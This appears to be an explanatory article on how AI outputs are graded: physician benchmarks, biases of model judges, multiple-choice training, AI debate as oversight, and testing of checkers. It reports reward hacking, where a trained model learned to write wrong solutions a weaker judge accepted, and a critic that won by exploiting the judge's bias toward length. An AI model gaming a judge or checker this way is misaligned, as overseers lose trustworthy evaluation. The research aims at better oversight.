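At least three physicians reviewed each case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*). They scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for the model GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, but about a third of the cases come from physicians who were trying to expose the models'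 weaknesses, which should have favored the human answers. The product's answers met more of the criteria than the physicians' answers did, but that may not mean patients would do better, since a doctor may leave out points that any colleague would take for granted.

### When another model is the judge

A person or model still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 does this one criterion at a time. Elsewhere, *model judges* rate whole answers or pick the better of two.

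Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same answers, using 3,000 examples. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.707, and the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.681, so GPT-4.1 was about as good a stand-in for a physician as another physician would have been. Neither number is high, and the comparison can't show who was right when GPT-4.1 and a physician disagreed.

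Model judges also have measurable biases. They tend to favor long answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 32% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for several versions of a stronger model, MiniMax. On a measure of preference for answers with meaningless padding, the small model scored 0.55 and the stronger one about 0.13.

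Equally capable judges can differ in strictness. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts, such as searching for an answer numerically instead of doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. The judges also tended to miss shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them.

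Two more studies confirm that panels of model judges help little when their members make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialized grading model had confidently contradicted the reference label. The median verdict of three stronger language models matched the grading model's answer in 82 of them. Some of the labels may be wrong, but if they are all right, the three models corrected only one of the 83 errors.

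All these tests use answers that nobody had optimized to please the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the effects of long training. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the reward was the share of yes votes. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to track the training.

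The model's accuracy on new problems rose at first, peaking at 72.6%. After that the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward and couldn't have known when to stop training. Training with an exact answer checker instead of the judge reached 77.3% accuracy.

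### Turning an open question into a choice

If a model has to choose between two given answers instead of writing one, a simple program can check its choice. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, used this to train models for creative writing and other open-ended tasks. They started from about 20,000 prompts, each with two answers, one marked as better. The model read both answers in random order, reasoned about them and replied "A" or "B". A program compared only the letter with the key, so padding or flattery couldn't earn a reward.

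When the models trained only on such choices, their own answers became very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small number of ordinary writing tasks, graded by a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. So they still needed a model judge, though a much less important one.

They compared the result with training on the reward model alone, averaging the scores on seven benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 3.29 points and an 8-billion-parameter one gained 2.30. A model that wasn't built to reason before answering gained only 0.50. The average is a crude measure because it mixes a benchmark scored out of 10 with others scored out of 100. Nearly half of the 3.29 points comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. With a different set of writing prompts, the same model gained 1.75 points. Zhang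 and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating open-ended tasks also relies heavily on model judges, which may score longer answers higher, but they found that the two training methods led to answers of similar length.

Practice at choosing answers improves writing, which is somewhat surprising and suggests that the two skills overlap. But the multiple-choice key records an earlier preference, so it doesn't create a right answer where there was none. If whoever made that choice believed a confidently stated falsehood, the program will reward the model for choosing the falsehood too.

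### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges which is right. They hoped that any argument for a false answer would contain a false step, which the opponent could point out to the judge.

Suppose Alice claims that a million receipts add up to $40 million, and Bob says that this is wrong. The judge has no time to add a million numbers. Instead:

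1. Alice has to state the totals for the first and second half of the receipts, and the judge checks that these add up to $40 million.
2. If Alice's claim is false, at least one of the two totals is false too. Bob picks that half.
3. They repeat this with the half that Bob picked. After 20 rounds one receipt is left, and the judge reads it.

The judge does 20 additions and reads one receipt, which won't match Alice's figure if she was lying. If she was right, she can state true totals at every step, so Bob's objection will lead to a receipt that matches her figure.

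Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes it, if both sides play as well as possible, a judge limited to polynomial time can get right answers to any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes confirming that the answer to an NP problem is "no", for which nobody knows a general kind of short certificate.

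The receipts are an easy case because Bob can add them up himself and find which half is wrong. Suppose instead that Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but every step looks plausible to him. If one step is wrong and he picks a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The judge can't take his word that there is a mistake, because he could say the same about a correct argument. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, is meant to reduce it, but experiments so far have mostly tested simpler forms of debate.

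Many early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. But consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

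Debate's clearest successes in 2024 came from reading-comprehension questions where only the debaters could see the text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out that the advantage weakened when the judge could see the text too. Some of the benefit had therefore come from the debaters' quotations rather than from better checking.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges chose between two statements before and after the debate, and the experiment did not hide a text from them.

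| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

The people started near or below 50% because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate helped, but 42% still ended up with the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. The share of right answers to those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence of a real effect.

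Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a model judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. In these pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections hardly changed.

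In the other two pairs, debate made no difference, because the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic also reduced how often the judge solved the problem itself. When the judge gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarized what each side had said. Where debate did help, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but asking for one independent critique takes little compute.

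Kenton and colleagues also used debate in training. They added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it whenever the judge voted against the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap between the judge alone (72.6%) and the exact checker (77.3%). More importantly, it stayed near that peak instead of falling as training continued.

This worked only because they limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to such tricks by default. The word limit prevents this one, but it also rules out objections that take more than 150 words to explain.

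### Checking the checker

Any of these checkers can be wrong, so developers have to test them before relying on them. The cheapest tests use outputs whose correct verdict is known. *UI-Mate* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Tencent, describes such tests for programs that check whether an AI agent has done an office task on a computer. Suppose the task is to export a spreadsheet as `report.pdf`, and the checker only looks for a file with that name:

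| Test | Example | Correct verdict | This checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched starting state | No `report.pdf` yet | Reject | Reject |
| Known good solution | The spreadsheet, exported from its menu | Accept | Accept |
| Plausible wrong result | An empty file called `report.pdf` | Reject | Accept |
| Different right solution | The spreadsheet, exported with another program | Accept | Accept |

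The first two tests catch gross errors, such as a checker for a speed improvement that also passes the old, slow code. These two tests aren't enough, because the checker and the known solution may share a blind spot. The Tencent team therefore has one AI agent build the task and its solution, and a second write the checker from the task description without seeing how the first agent solved it. The third test reveals wrong solutions that the checker passes, and the fourth reveals correct ones that it rejects.

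Developers can test a checker on unlabeled outputs by comparing it with a slower, more trusted one on a sample. Agnoli's team used a program to decide whether the cited pages supported the statements in Google's summaries, and had people judge 100 of those statements too. The program agreed with the people on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the people found support that the program had missed, so the program underestimated how often the cited pages supported the summaries.

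Once the sample has given the true-pass rate *t* and the false-pass rate *f*, one can correct the total. If the checker accepts a share *a* of all outputs, then

$$\text{share of outputs that are right}=\frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

If a checker accepts 80% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and it accepts 40% of all outputs, then about 43% of the outputs are right. Agnoli's team corrected for checker errors in this way and estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements had support. The correction doesn't show which statements had support, and with a sample of only 100, the error rates are uncertain.

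Training a model against a checker can raise the checker's false-pass rate, so developers also have to compare its verdicts with the correct answers again, using the trained model's outputs. Kenton and colleagues made this comparison throughout training, which is how they noticed that their judge was getting worse.

They could do so because mathematics problems have answer keys, and the other debate experiments also used questions with known answers. Nobody has an answer key for a research plan or a long piece of medical advice. Developers can ask experts to grade a sample, but experts disagree with each other and can share a mistake. The work may also eventually be too difficult for them to grade.

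Some tests of a judge don't require knowing the right verdict. One can swap the order of two answers, add padding, or change a dose in a good answer and see whether the judge notices. A judge that fails these tests is unreliable, but one that passes may still miss errors that nobody thought to plant. Another option is to test a method on mathematics or programming and assume that it works equally well elsewhere. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help with tasks such as designing experiments, where a critic might point out a hidden assumption, but they call this an untested hypothesis.
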